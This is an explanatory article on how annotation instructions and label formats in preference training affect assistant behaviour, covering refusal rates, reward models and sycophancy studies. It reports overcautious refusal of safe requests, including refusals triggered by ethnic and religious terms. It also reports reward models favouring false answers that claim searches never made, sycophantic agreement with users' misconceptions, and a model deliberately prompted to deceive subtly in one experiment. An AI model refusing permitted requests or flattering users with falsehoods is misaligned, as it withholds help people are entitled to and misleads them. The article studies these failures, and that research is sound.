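| OPT 2.7B | Helpfulness only | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| OPT 2.7B | Full dataset | 26.0% | 62.5% |
| OPT 2.7B | Filtered | 21.4% | 59.3% |

Adding the harmlessness data made the models refuse many more unsafe prompts, but they also began to refuse between 16% and 34% of safe ones. Many of these refusals had little to do with safety. After training on the full dataset, GPT-2 tended to say that it was sorry but did not understand the question. "Sorry" appeared in 20% of its responses, compared with 0.1% after training on helpfulness data alone. This fits the audit's finding that 44.5% of preferred replies were failures.

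The training method may have exaggerated the effect. Before training the models on the comparisons, Chehbouni and colleagues had them imitate the preferred replies, including the confused ones. Anthropic did not include that step. The experiment shows that this dataset can teach small models to refuse safe requests, but it can't separate the effect of the instruction's wording from the effect of the poor replies.

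Refusals also depended on which group a prompt mentioned. The researchers inserted each of the 50 identity terms into 50 XSTest prompts related to discrimination. GPT-2 trained on the full dataset refused 92% of safe prompts about African American people and 88% of those about Hispanic people, but only 30% of those with the word "young" and 20% of those with "older".

This probably happened because annotators could choose how to provoke the model, and many used racist language. "Muslim" and "Jewish" appeared more often in the harmlessness conversations, while "old", "young" and "American" appeared more often in the helpfulness ones. A model could therefore learn to treat the name of a group as a sign of danger. Training on the filtered data reduced refusals of safe prompts for almost every identity term. But on XSTest as a whole, all three models also refused fewer unsafe prompts, so the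 filter removed more than just the mistakes.

Better guidelines could have addressed this by asking annotators for harmless conversations about the same subjects. Anthropic did something similar partway through the project, when it sent its regular annotators a list of advanced suggestions. One was to ask for help with tasks that only looked bad, such as turning an angry email full of swearing into a friendly one. Anthropic explained that such requests would help it distinguish helpfulness from harmlessness more precisely.

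### Changing the instruction

For the tests in *Constitutional AI*, Anthropic added an instruction that if two responses were similarly harmless, annotators should choose the more nuanced, transparent and thoughtful one over the more evasive one. In the example about private messages, annotators following this instruction would choose the explained refusal over both the flat refusal and the nonsense.

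Annotators followed the new instruction only when comparing trained models with each other, so they judged the assistant by a standard it had not been trained to meet. The human harmlessness labels in the training data predated the instruction, so Bai and colleagues thought their reward model probably still favoured evasiveness.

The researchers converted the results into Elo scores, which rate models by their wins and losses, as in chess. They compared an assistant trained only on helpfulness data with one trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data. The second had been much more harmless in the earlier project, but the gap was much smaller under the new instruction. Bai and colleagues believe that penalising evasiveness lowered the second assistant's score and raised the first one's.

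The instruction may not explain the whole change, because Anthropic had also replaced its Upwork and Mechanical Turk annotators with workers from Surge AI and improved the language models it started from.

A comparison within the new tests avoids most of these problems. As training continued, the harmlessness Elo score of the assistant trained on both kinds of data began to fall. The researchers also used a language model to predict how harmful people would rate its responses to 64 difficult prompts, and on this measure it became steadily less harmful. If the assistant was doing less harm but losing more comparisons, annotators were probably penalising something else, and evasiveness is the obvious candidate. The assistant trained only on helpfulness also had a falling Elo score, but it became more harmful on the other measure, which could explain the fall.

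One added sentence in the instructions can therefore change which model appears safer. It is less certain whether that sentence would have produced a less evasive assistant, because the researchers did not collect new human training labels under the new rule. The paper's main assistant was "virtually never evasive", but it was first trained on replies rewritten to be less harmful, and then learned harmlessness from AI-generated labels.

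An instruction that rewards thoughtful responses can also reward ones that only sound thoughtful, and even that assistant developed stock phrases when the researchers trained it for too long. Asked whether white people are superior, it clearly rejected the idea, then assured the user that they were valued and worthy exactly as they were.

### How much was the instruction to blame?

Having annotators judge only harm probably contributed more to evasiveness than whether they picked the more harmful or the more harmless reply. Under either instruction, a flat refusal is as good as an explained one. Asking for the more harmful reply added to the problem by steering conversations away from good answers, mainly in later turns.

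Bai and colleagues could make their models more or less avoidant by changing the mixture of prompts in training, which strongly affected how often the models refused. But adding ordinary requests can't teach a model to refuse well. For that, the data has to include comparisons in which raters prefer a good refusal to a poor one.

A better instruction would have worked only if annotators also had better replies to choose from. If the only choices are spyware instructions and nonsense, an annotator told to reward thoughtful responses still has to choose the nonsense. Anthropic's first assistant seems to have often produced such pairs. The company could have let annotators write a better answer. Near the end of the project, it let some of its Upwork annotators edit one of the replies, and it recorded the edited version as better than the original.

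Collecting helpfulness and harmlessness data separately may have given the reward models another shortcut. Bai and colleagues suggested that their models might first classify a conversation as one kind or the other, then apply the matching standard. A safe question that resembles a harmful one could then be scored by the wrong standard. This might also explain why the assistant sometimes kept giving evasive replies for the rest of a conversation after one objectionable request.

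Models can also learn to refuse too much from training that doesn't involve comparing responses. Developers often train them on harmful requests paired with refusals. According to *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026), models trained this way learn to associate refusal with harmless wording that appears in the harmful requests. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", an ordinary programming question that contains the words "how to kill a python". More careful instructions for comparing responses would not remove this cause of excessive refusal.

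### Over-refusal in 2025 and 2026

Researchers now usually call this problem over-refusal, meaning that a model declines a request it could safely answer. The term is broader than evasiveness because it also covers models that refuse a safe request and explain their reasons at length.

Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested 21 models that anyone can download, most of them released between 2023 and early 2025. One of their tests, OR-Bench, contains safe requests that look dangerous. Language models judged the responses. These are the results for five of the models:

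| Model | Safe requests refused | Harmful requests that led to unsafe responses |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Falcon-3-7B | 9.47% | 0.00% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Across all 21 models, the two rates were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.03. Qwen did well on both measures and Airavata did badly on both. Refusal rates were also fairly stable within a model family across generations and sizes. Al Hasan and Biswas take this stability as a sign that refusals depend more on how developers train their models after the initial training on text prediction than on size or architecture. They did not examine annotation guidelines, so their results can't show which training choices were responsible.

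These results weaken the idea that making a model safer inevitably makes it refuse too often. Chehbouni and colleagues reviewed 100 influential papers that cited Anthropic's 2022 work and found that half mentioned such a trade-off, treating it as inherent to safety rather than as a possible result of poor data or crude objectives.

Some of the demographic pattern has also persisted. Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.3% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people and 11.5% of those that mentioned Latino people. Llama-3-8B refused to respond to someone who said they were proud to be Jewish, on the grounds that a reply might seem discriminatory.

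The newest commercial models refuse far less often in their developers' own tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports how often five recent Claude models refused harmless requests about sensitive subjects, written in seven languages. Without a system prompt (standing instructions from the developer), the models refused between 0% and 0.59% of the requests. On Anthropic's website, which adds a system prompt, four of the models refused between 0.34% and 1.54%.

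A single model can still show a trade-off between avoiding harm and answering harmless requests. Without the system prompt, Fable 5.1 refused none of the harmless requests and avoided assisting with 94.67% of the harmful ones. With the prompt, it refused 0.34% of the harmless requests and avoided assisting with 99.53% of the harmful ones. Many of its failures resembled explained refusals that included too much information. In one case, it declined to name a dose for injecting a drug, then described how to make an injection safer. Anthropic graded such answers strictly and counted many as failures because of their practical detail, even when they discouraged drug use.

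These rates describe the model alone. Anthropic also uses separate classifiers, which check conversations for dangerous biology and cybersecurity content and can block a request that the model would have answered. When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, released in June 2026, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. In Anthropic's early data, more than 95% of sessions had no such switch, according to Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, but the share varies greatly by subject. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that when the testing firm Artificial Analysis ran its tasks, the older model answered about 8% of them, mostly science questions. Another firm, Vals AI, found that Fable 5 refused nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions.

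*Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic reduced the biology blocks by about 85% to avoid stopping legitimate work. Anthropic continued to block areas such as virology and toxicology, where the same knowledge can serve research or weapons. It said that Fable 5.1's cybersecurity classifiers would still stop some harmless requests because it wanted a wider safety margin for a more capable model.

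## One overall judgement or separate ratings of several attributes

Anthropic's annotators judged helpfulness in some conversations and harm in others, so they never had to weigh the two against each other when comparing responses. Most developers want an assistant that does well on both. They can ask annotators for a holistic judgement, a single verdict on which response is better, or for attribute ratings. With attribute ratings, annotators score qualities such as helpfulness and correctness separately, and the developer then combines the scores.

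### Who sets the trade-off

The usual way to combine attribute ratings is a weighted sum:

$$R = w_1 a_1 + w_2 a_2 + \dots + w_k a_k$$

A response's total score is w₁a₁ + … + w_k a_k, where a₁ to a_k are its scores on k attributes and w₁ to w_k are the weights that the developer gives them. Suppose response A scores 4 for helpfulness and 2 for correctness, while B scores 3 and 4. If helpfulness has weight w and correctness has weight 1 − w, A's total is 4w + 2(1 − w) = 2 + 2w, and B's is 3w + 4(1 − w) = 4 − w. A has the higher total only if w is more than two-thirds. A scores one point higher than B for helpfulness but two points lower for correctness, so helpfulness needs more than twice the weight of correctness.

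An annotator who gives a holistic judgement makes the same trade-off without stating the weights. Suppose all annotators would give A and B these scores, but only 30% of them put more than two-thirds of the weight on helpfulness. Those 30% choose A and the rest choose B. Two annotators picked at random will agree only 58% of the time, even though they would give the same scores. The fitted reward for B will be higher than that for A by ln(0.7 / 0.3), or about 0.85, and this difference depends on which annotators the developer hired.

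Written priorities such as InstructGPT's give the developer some control over overall judgements, but each annotator still decides what counts as "much more helpful". With attribute ratings, the developer decides how much each attribute counts and can change this later. If a medical product needs a weight of 0.3 on helpfulness instead of 0.7, the developer can recalculate every reward from the same labels. *Steerable Pluralism* (2025) similarly uses attribute scores from NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 dataset to define many targets and test how well models can steer towards each one.

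### Separate labels for helpfulness and harm

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, tested whether separating the qualities also improves the labels. Their annotators first marked each response as safe or unsafe, counting it as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as privacy violation, financial crime and self-harm. They then ranked responses to the same prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, ignoring the other quality each time. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed and well-organised answer ranks higher for helpfulness, while a refusal that mentions the legal risks ranks higher for harmlessness.

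For contrast, the researchers took the responses from their first round of training and had annotators give one overall preference.

| Measure | Separate labels | One combined label |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between annotators | 69.00% for helpfulness, 66.53% for safety | 61.65% |
| Labels approved by researchers in a 10% quality inspection | At least 90% | Below 80% |

If chance agreement is 50%, kappa is 0.38 for helpfulness and 0.33 for safety, but only 0.23 for the combined label.

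Agreeing more often on each attribute does not guarantee agreement overall. If agreement on helpfulness were independent of agreement on safety, two annotators would agree on both for only 46% of pairs. The developer also needs a rule for pairs where the two labels conflict. If the safety label always takes precedence, annotators will agree on the result as often as they agree on safety, which is 66.53% of the time. That is about 5 points higher than agreement on the combined label, and this difference is a fairer comparison than the 7 points for helpfulness.

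The annotators' preparation may explain some of the difference. They struggled at first to separate helpfulness from harmlessness, so Dai and colleagues wrote one guide to the harm categories and another to the distinction between the two rankings. The researchers do not describe a similar guide to weighing the qualities against each other. The inspection rate for separate labels may also partly reflect which batches the researchers accepted, because a batch had to meet a 90% standard to pass.

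### How separate labels train an assistant

From the helpfulness rankings, Dai and colleagues trained an ordinary reward model. From the harmlessness rankings they trained a cost model, which gives higher scores to more harmful responses. An ordinary reward model has no meaningful zero, but here the safe and unsafe labels supplied one. An extra term in the loss pushed the cost of unsafe responses above 0 and the cost of safe ones below it. The researchers could then set a limit on harm:

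$$\text{maximise } \mathbb{E}[R(x,y)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C(x,y)] + d \le 0$$

R is the reward, C is the cost, and the developer chooses d to make the limit on harm stricter or looser. In practice, training maximises R − λC and keeps adjusting the weight λ to meet that limit. λ rises when the average cost is over the limit, so harm counts for more, and falls when the cost is under it, so training concentrates on helpfulness.

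The researchers compared this method with seven fixed weights on cost, from 0.01 to 100. Very high and very low weights improved one quality but worsened the other. Weights of 1 and 2 worked better, but OpenAI's GPT-4 judged the gains from the adjustable weight to be larger.

The assistant trained on combined labels became notably more helpful, but its harmlessness improved much less than that of the assistant trained with Safe RLHF. Besides separate rankings, the Safe RLHF assistant had safety labels for individual responses and a different training method, so it is unclear how much the separate rankings contributed. They probably contributed something, because harmlessness also improved much less when the researchers replaced the cost model with a classifier that only predicted whether a response was safe.

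Over three rounds of training, the share of harmful responses on the researchers' test prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. The whole drop cannot be attributed to separate labels, because the researchers did not run a three-round version with combined labels, and from the second round onwards they also added prompts designed to provoke harm.

### Asking about one rule at a time

Harm is a broad category, and annotators may disagree about what it includes. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) divided harm into specific rules while training Sparrow, a DeepMind assistant that could search the web and show its evidence. Sparrow had 23 short rules, including "Do not make statements which are threatening" and a ban on financial advice.

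In one task, annotators made a holistic judgement by picking the best of several responses. In the other, they saw a single rule, tried to make the assistant break it, and then marked whether it had.

To test whether specific rules helped, the researchers collected 1,078 conversations. Participants tried to make the assistant break a specific rule in about half of them and a general rule against harmful statements in the rest. Other people then judged each conversation against every rule, with two of them checking each rule. Their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.53 on whether the assistant had broken any specific harm rule and 0.37 on whether it had broken the general one. The 95% confidence intervals, 0.47–0.59 and 0.29–0.46, do not overlap. Both figures come from the same conversations, so the gap cannot be due to one set being easier to judge.

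The specific rules also helped a model to detect violations. Given one conversation that broke a rule and one that did not, a model that judged each rule separately would give the violation the higher score 85% of the time, compared with 77% for a model that learned only whether any rule had been broken. With half the training data, the figures were 81% and 69%. Some of the gap may come from the models' different designs. The rule-by-rule model took the text of the rule as input and produced a yes or no, while the general one had a new output layer that produced a score.

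When Glaese and colleagues trained an assistant only on people's overall preferences, people liked its responses much more, but it broke the rules more often. Adding a reward for following the rules reduced the violations, as did adding conversations in which people or models had tried to provoke violations. In the final tests, participants who tried to make the final assistant, Sparrow, break a particular rule succeeded in 8% of conversations.

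Sparrow was no better than the untrained baseline at resisting attempts to make it break the rules against stereotypes, insults, and medical or legal advice. The researchers had collected less data on these rules, and convincing support for a bad answer was often available on the web. They suspected that the holistic labels also contributed, because many of the people who chose the best response had never worked on the rules task and may have unknowingly chosen responses that broke a rule.

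### Marking errors in the text

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, had annotators mark where each error occurred in a model's answer. The annotators read a question, some Wikipedia passages and the answer, then highlighted text that was irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent, and statements that the passages contradicted or did not support. They also noted missing information and corrected the answer. In a separate task, people from the same group of 15 annotators compared four answers to each question in pairs. They were supposed to consider every error they could find, but did not mark any.

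Each task took about 6 minutes per question and cost $1.65. Annotators read four answers in the comparison task but only one in the marking task, so marking took about four times as long per answer.

Two annotators marked the same 300 examples. They agreed 83% of the time on whether part of a sentence was irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent, 92% on whether a sentence contained a factual error, and 85% on whether the answer was complete. They seldom highlighted exactly the same words. Chance accounts for much of the agreement. About 75% of answers were incomplete, so two people guessing in that proportion would agree on completeness 62.5% of the time. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is about 0.60 for completeness. Wu and colleagues report that agreement was still higher than for the pairwise comparisons, and they credit the more concrete definitions.

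The researchers trained one reward model for each kind of error. They also trained a holistic reward model on the comparisons. The holistic model predicted annotators' choices only 57.2% of the time, while the completeness model picked the more complete answer 70.9% of the time. The completeness model's training pairs may have been more consistent, though, because software created them by checking answers against the annotators' corrections.

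Annotators then evaluated the resulting assistants on 200 questions. Detailed labels clearly improved the qualities that annotators had marked. The assistant trained on marked errors made fewer factual mistakes than the one trained on holistic preferences, and its answer was more complete in 19.5% of cases and less complete in 9.5%. The evidence that it gave better answers overall is weak. Annotators preferred its answer on 61 questions (30.5%) and the other assistant's on 49 (24.5%), and saw a tie on the rest. A difference this small could easily be due to chance.

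Some of the benefit may also come from knowing where an error is. In another experiment, Wu and colleagues measured toxicity with an existing automatic detector. Scoring the text after every sentence, rather than once at the end, reduced the toxicity of the worst responses from 0.130 to 0.081. Toxicity was the only attribute measured, so the improvement cannot have come from rating several attributes separately.

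In the question-answering experiment, Wu and colleagues changed the assistant's behaviour by reducing the weight on relevance from 0.4 to 0.2 while keeping the weights on accuracy and completeness fixed. The answers became 46% longer. As measured by the reward models, the share of sentences without factual errors rose from 76% to 86%, but the share of text that was relevant and not repetitive fell from 64% to 43%. When they removed the relevance reward entirely, the assistant copied long stretches of the Wikipedia passages.

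### Ratings and preferences for the same responses

The studies so far changed both the labels and the way the researchers used them. NVIDIA ran a closer comparison, in which the same people rated and compared the same responses. In the first stage, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, had about 1,000 annotators score responses to 10,681 prompts from 0 to 4 on five attributes. The table gives agreement as weighted kappa:

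| Attribute | Agreement at first | Final agreement | Correlation with helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.465 | 0.791 | – |
| Correctness | 0.472 | 0.793 | 0.943 |
| Coherence | 0.169 | 0.428 | 0.498 |
| Complexity | 0.293 | 0.427 | 0.181 |
| Verbosity | 0.342 | 0.548 | 0.060 |

Agreement rose partly because NVIDIA clarified how the guidelines applied to unusual cases, and partly because it removed unreliable annotators and disputed ratings. Annotators agreed more about how helpful a response was than about how wordy it was, even though wordiness is a narrower question. Coherence had the lowest agreement at first, probably in part because its scores varied little. Nearly every response was coherent, and the average score was 3.64 out of 4.

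After scoring both responses, the annotators chose the better one, said how much better it was and explained why. They could not choose a tie, but they could reject both responses as invalid. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) used the scores and the choices to train reward models, starting from the same language model, and tested the reward models on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts, each with one better and one worse response.

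| Labels used for training | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Ratings of all five attributes | 92.4 |
| Helpfulness ratings only | 93.0 |
| Preferences, ignoring their strength | 91.5 |
| Preferences, with strong ones counting more | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness ratings, then preferences with strong ones counting more | 93.7 |

The best model trained on ratings and the best one trained only on preferences scored 0.3 points apart. With this number of test prompts, each score is uncertain by about half a point, so neither kind of label was clearly better. Counting a "much better" choice three times as heavily as a "slightly better" one made more difference than the kind of label, adding 1.2 points.

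Using both kinds of label produced the best result, perhaps because they contain different information. A score indicates how good a response is in absolute terms, while a choice can separate two responses with the same score. Annotators consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness scores.

This experiment compares scoring responses with choosing between them more than it compares separate attributes with an overall verdict. The best ratings-based model used only helpfulness, which is close to an overall verdict, and adding the other four attributes did not improve it. The annotators had scored all five attributes just before they chose, which may have made their choices more careful than quick overall judgements. NVIDIA kept this order of scoring before choosing for HelpSteer3-Preference in 2025.

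The order may also explain why choices and scores matched so well. The difference between two responses' helpfulness scores correlated at 0.90 with the strength of the preference. The match was much weaker in Dsouza and Kovatchev's study, where students scored and compared responses on separate occasions.

### Do attributes add up to the overall verdict?

A weighted sum works only if the developer has the right weights. To train assistants on HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues combined the predicted scores as follows:

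$$\text{goodness} = 0.65 \times \text{helpfulness} + 0.8 \times \text{correctness} + 0.45 \times \text{coherence}$$

Complexity and verbosity had zero weight. NVIDIA's researchers chose the weights that best separated better responses from worse ones in the RewardBench benchmark, though they could have set the trade-off between attributes themselves.

With these weights, response B from the earlier example beats A by 5.15 to 4.20 if they are equally coherent. Few real pairs would have looked like that one, because helpfulness and correctness scores were strongly correlated. Changing their relative weights would therefore seldom have changed the winner. The sum also counts correctness twice if annotators had already considered it when they scored helpfulness.

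In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (March 2026), Hwang, Naik and colleagues tested more directly whether attributes explain an overall verdict. Five experts, mostly computer scientists with PhDs, read long reports that AI systems had written to answer research questions. They ranked three reports at a time by their own preference. For some questions, they first judged each report's relevance, its coverage of the subject, and whether its citations supported its claims.

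The experts' rankings matched their own attribute scores to widely varying degrees, and no single set of weights would have reproduced everyone's rankings. One expert's rankings were closest to their scores for relevance and coverage. Another put much more weight on whether the sources supported the claims. Qualities outside the main attributes, such as organisation and flow, also seemed to influence the rankings to different extents.

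The sample was small, with about 30 pairs from each of four experts and 15 from the fifth, so some of the variation between them is probably noise. But differences in how experts weigh attributes would help explain why, in a larger part of the study, two experts agreed on only 55% of pairs when ties counted as a separate answer.

The study also shows that an overall ranking reveals little about a single attribute. When Hwang and colleagues had an AI rater score the reports for coverage, its scores matched the experts' overall rankings for about 25% of pairs and their coverage ratings for 58% to 60%.

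Even with the right weights, adding up ratings lets strength in one attribute make up for weakness in another. A clear, friendly answer about a medicine is still useless if it gives the wrong dose. Dai and colleagues partly avoided this problem by setting a limit on harm, although the limit applied to the average response, not to each one. To choose among several responses from Sparrow, Glaese and colleagues multiplied the probabilities of following each rule and took the geometric mean, which falls sharply if any probability is close to zero. Suppose a response has a 1% chance of complying with one of 23 rules and is certain to comply with the rest. The ordinary average is 0.96, while the geometric mean is 0.82, about four times as far below 1.

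### Halo effects

Separate ratings are useful only if annotators judge the attributes separately. In a halo effect, a general impression influences every score, so an annotator who likes a response may rate it as more accurate without checking.

The correlation of 0.943 between helpfulness and correctness in HelpSteer2 is consistent with a halo effect. Wang and colleagues instead argue that most of the responses were coherent, so factual accuracy determined which were helpful. The correlation was lower, at 0.853, in the first HelpSteer dataset, where the responses were less coherent. But that dataset had only one annotator per response, while HelpSteer2 averaged scores from several people. Averaging reduces the random errors that weaken a correlation, so the increase does not show which explanation is right.

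Any halo seems to have been limited, since coherence had a much weaker correlation with helpfulness and verbosity had almost none. A developer could test whether a halo linked helpfulness and correctness by having different people rate each one, or by comparing the correctness scores with a careful fact-check.

Wu and colleagues used a rule to stop annotators from penalising the same words twice. If a passage was irrelevant, annotators marked it as irrelevant and did not check whether it was true. This keeps the labels distinct but leaves no record of false statements in irrelevant text.

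### The cost of more questions

Hwang and colleagues' experts took 45 to 50 minutes to read and rank three reports, and 90 minutes when they also judged the attributes. At their average pay of $31 an hour, this raised the cost of each set of three reports from about $25 to $46.50. Much of the extra work was checking whether citations supported particular claims, so simpler attributes would add less time.

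NVIDIA's main expense was having several people annotate each HelpSteer2 response, 3.41 on average. The company and its vendor eventually discarded about half of all the annotations. When Glaese and colleagues tested Sparrow's full list of 23 rules, they gave each annotator at most five rules per conversation to avoid tiring them. At that rate, checking one conversation against every rule takes at least five people, or at least ten if two people check each rule. The researchers checked the full list only for this experiment, and normally asked about just the rule that the participant had tried to break.

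### What a list of attributes leaves out

An annotator can base a holistic judgement on any quality, including ones the developer never thought of, while attribute ratings cover only the listed attributes. HelpSteer2 has no attribute for formatting, for example, but Zhang and colleagues found that formatting contributed to 32% of the disputes they examined in that dataset. A reward model trained only on ratings of correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity would have no direct way to learn whether people like headings and bullet points.

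An overall question can catch some problems that a list of specific attributes misses. This is one reason to keep helpfulness in HelpSteer2, even though it overlaps with correctness. Glaese and colleagues found a similar use for the general rule against harm. Agreement was lower on this rule than on the specific ones. But in at least 19 of the conversations where participants tried to make the model break it, about 3%, they uncovered harms that no specific rule covered. All of these harms involved dangerous information or misinformation, so the researchers knew which subjects needed new rules.

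## Checking facts or judging how an answer reads

The reliability of a correctness score depends on the annotator's knowledge of the facts. Someone who knows why the sky is blue can reject the sentence about the sea at once. Anyone else has to look it up or go by how convincing it sounds. Annotators given a definition of truthfulness like InstructGPT's know what to look for, but they still have to find it, and developers differ widely in how much fact-checking they ask for.

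| Instruction | Time it adds | Errors most likely to get through |
|---|---|---|
| Do not consult outside sources | None | False claims about anything the annotator doesn't already know |
| No mention of checking | Usually little | False claims that sound too plausible to prompt a search |
| Check when unsure | Seconds to many minutes, as the annotator chooses | False claims the annotator feels sure about or has no time to check |
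| Find evidence for each claim | Several minutes per response | False claims with a source that seems to support them |

### Asking for honesty without expecting checks

In 2022, Anthropic told its annotators that "lying isn't helpful" and that they should reward only responses that were both helpful and honest. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic think this is probably why their models became somewhat more honest. But they didn't expect annotators to do much fact-checking, and annotators often preferred responses with dead links, which the researchers considered among the easiest lies to expose.

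Incentives might explain this failure. Lack of time or expertise does not, because opening a link takes seconds and requires no special knowledge. Anthropic did not select annotators by the accuracy of their labels, and about 80% of the data came from Mechanical Turk, where workers are usually paid per task. An annotator who opened every link would therefore have earned less per hour and gained nothing in return.

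In Anthropic's honesty tests, the reward model trained on these labels made its worst mistake on a question about how US presidential elections work, strongly preferring a false answer to an admission of ignorance. In the rejected reply, the assistant said it didn't know and suggested a Google search. In the preferred one, it claimed to have done that search, named a government website and said there are 270 electors, of whom a candidate needs at least 250. There are actually 538, and a candidate needs 270.

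Annotators' habits may not be the whole explanation, because Anthropic's researchers wrote the false reply themselves and the reward model had trained only on text from language models. The honest reply was also useless, so an annotator who neither knew the numbers nor looked them up would have had good reason to choose the false one.

Bai and colleagues did not focus on honesty in the project. They suspected that other methods would teach it better than human feedback, since many sources of truth do not depend on human judgement.

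### Confident wording and missed errors

In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested whether a confident tone makes errors harder to notice. They had five language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, using hidden instructions to make some responses sound authoritative and persuasive and others cautious and uncertain. Annotators from the research platform Prolific then marked whether each response contained various kinds of error. To estimate the true error rates, the researchers carefully labeled 300 of the responses themselves.

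The table leaves out responses where the model refused the request. An inconsistency is a place where the response misrepresents something in the request, such as an article the model was asked to summarise.

| Tone | Factual errors: annotators | Factual errors: researchers | Inconsistencies: annotators | Inconsistencies: researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
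| Ordinary | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |

The researchers found factual errors twice as often in assertive responses as in cautious ones. Annotators reported errors three times as often in cautious responses as in assertive ones, and their rate for assertive responses was less than a tenth of the researchers' rate.

The researchers' rates are rough, because they divided 300 responses among five styles, two of which varied the complexity of the language, leaving at most about 60 for each. The difference between 20.3% and 24.6% could easily be chance. Cautious responses also tended to be shorter, so they contained fewer claims that could be wrong. The researchers could also see the tone of each response and knew what they were testing. But none of this is likely to explain the 22-point gap between their rate and the annotators' on the assertive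 responses.

The instructions asked the annotators to check facts with Wikipedia or Google. They earned £0.60 for each pair of responses, and the median pay was a little over £13 an hour, which works out at less than three minutes per pair. A single web search could have used up much of that time, in which they also had to read a request and two responses, look for seven kinds of error in each response and give each an overall score.

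Annotators' judgements of accuracy also depended on qualities unrelated to accuracy. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed a response that the model had written for a different request. The mismatch made the response useless as an answer but didn't make its facts any less true, and the instructions asked annotators to judge facts regardless of the request. Annotators still marked more factual errors in these responses, which looks like another halo effect.

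A separate group gave each response an overall score from 1 to 5, based on whatever they considered important. Refusing a reasonable request lowered these scores the most, while factual errors and inconsistencies had a much smaller effect. The scores also correlated with assertiveness at 0.68, although this may be because better responses sound more assertive.

A small calculation shows how much checking it would take to overcome a taste for confidence. Suppose one response is assertive and false, and the other is cautious and true. An annotator who notices the error chooses the true response. One who misses it chooses the assertive response 70% of the time. If annotators notice the error with probability d, the chance that they choose the true response is

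$$P(\text{true response chosen}) = d + 0.3(1 - d)$$

If raters catch 9% of errors, they choose the true response only 36% of the time, and the reward model learns to score the false one higher. This preference reverses only when raters catch more than about 29% of errors. An instruction that raised the share caught from 9% to 20% would improve the labels, but raters would still choose the false response most of the time.

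### Judging without outside sources

Some experiments forbid people from checking facts, to measure how well they can judge an argument by reading it. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) did this in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to give answers likely to win approval, for example by agreeing with a user who is wrong.

Researchers collected 266 misconceptions, about half from an existing test of truthfulness and a podcast about health myths, and the rest from GPT-4. In each prompt, a user stated a misconception and asked for a comment. Annotators saw one response that agreed with the user and one that corrected and explained the mistake. The instructions were minimal, and annotators chose the better response without using outside sources to check facts. Five people judged each pair, for 1,330 comparisons in all.

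The false responses were unusually persuasive. The researchers told a model to deceive people subtly, generated 4,096 attempts for each misconception and used a reward model to pick the best. The truthful responses did not go through this selection.

People tended to choose the truthful response, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. Sharma and colleagues conclude that people prefer a well-written falsehood often enough to matter, and that feedback from non-experts may not be enough to eliminate sycophancy.

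The researchers measured difficulty by how likely Anthropic's Claude 2 rated each misconception to be true. The easiest group included "sound can travel through a vacuum", and the hardest included the claim that every non-constant polynomial has at least one real root. An annotator who remembers that x² + 1 is never zero for real x can reject the second claim immediately. Other annotators can only compare two confident explanations unless they search the web, which would probably settle the question in a minute.

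Some of the apparent mistakes may not have been mistakes. The list of misconceptions includes debatable claims, such as the claim that Weight Watchers is a sensible programme. The researchers warn that a few of the misconceptions may be true, and they describe the dataset as a proof of concept.

The annotators were also judging responses to someone else's misconception. Sharma and colleagues expected this to make the feedback more reliable, since a person who holds a false belief may be more easily persuaded by a response that confirms it. Annotators who write their own prompts, as Anthropic's did, lack this protection.

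A developer collecting training data would have little reason to forbid annotators from checking facts. But the ban mimics an important case, in which annotators have to judge answers on subjects beyond their expertise. It also mimics the case in which annotators are free to check but don't bother.

### Asking what the sources support

A developer can make the model supply evidence instead of sending annotators to search for it. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to search the web, collect quotations and cite them in its answers. Most of the questions came from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations.

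Annotators did not have to establish whether a claim was true, which the researchers thought would be difficult and subjective. They judged whether it was supported, meaning that it was common knowledge or that a reliable reference backed it up. The full procedure was as follows:

1. Read the question and flag it if it made no sense or should not be answered.
2. Read the first answer and its references, and rate how trustworthy those references were.
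3. Mark how well supported and how relevant each claim in the answer was.
4. Do the same for the second answer.
5. Compare the answers on unsupported claims, irrelevant material, useful information and coherence.
6. Decide which answer was more useful overall.

Unsupported information came first in the suggested order of priorities, ahead of whether the answer addressed the core question. Coherence came fourth out of five, so raters were supposed to prefer a clumsy answer with no unsupported claims to a fluent answer that contained one.

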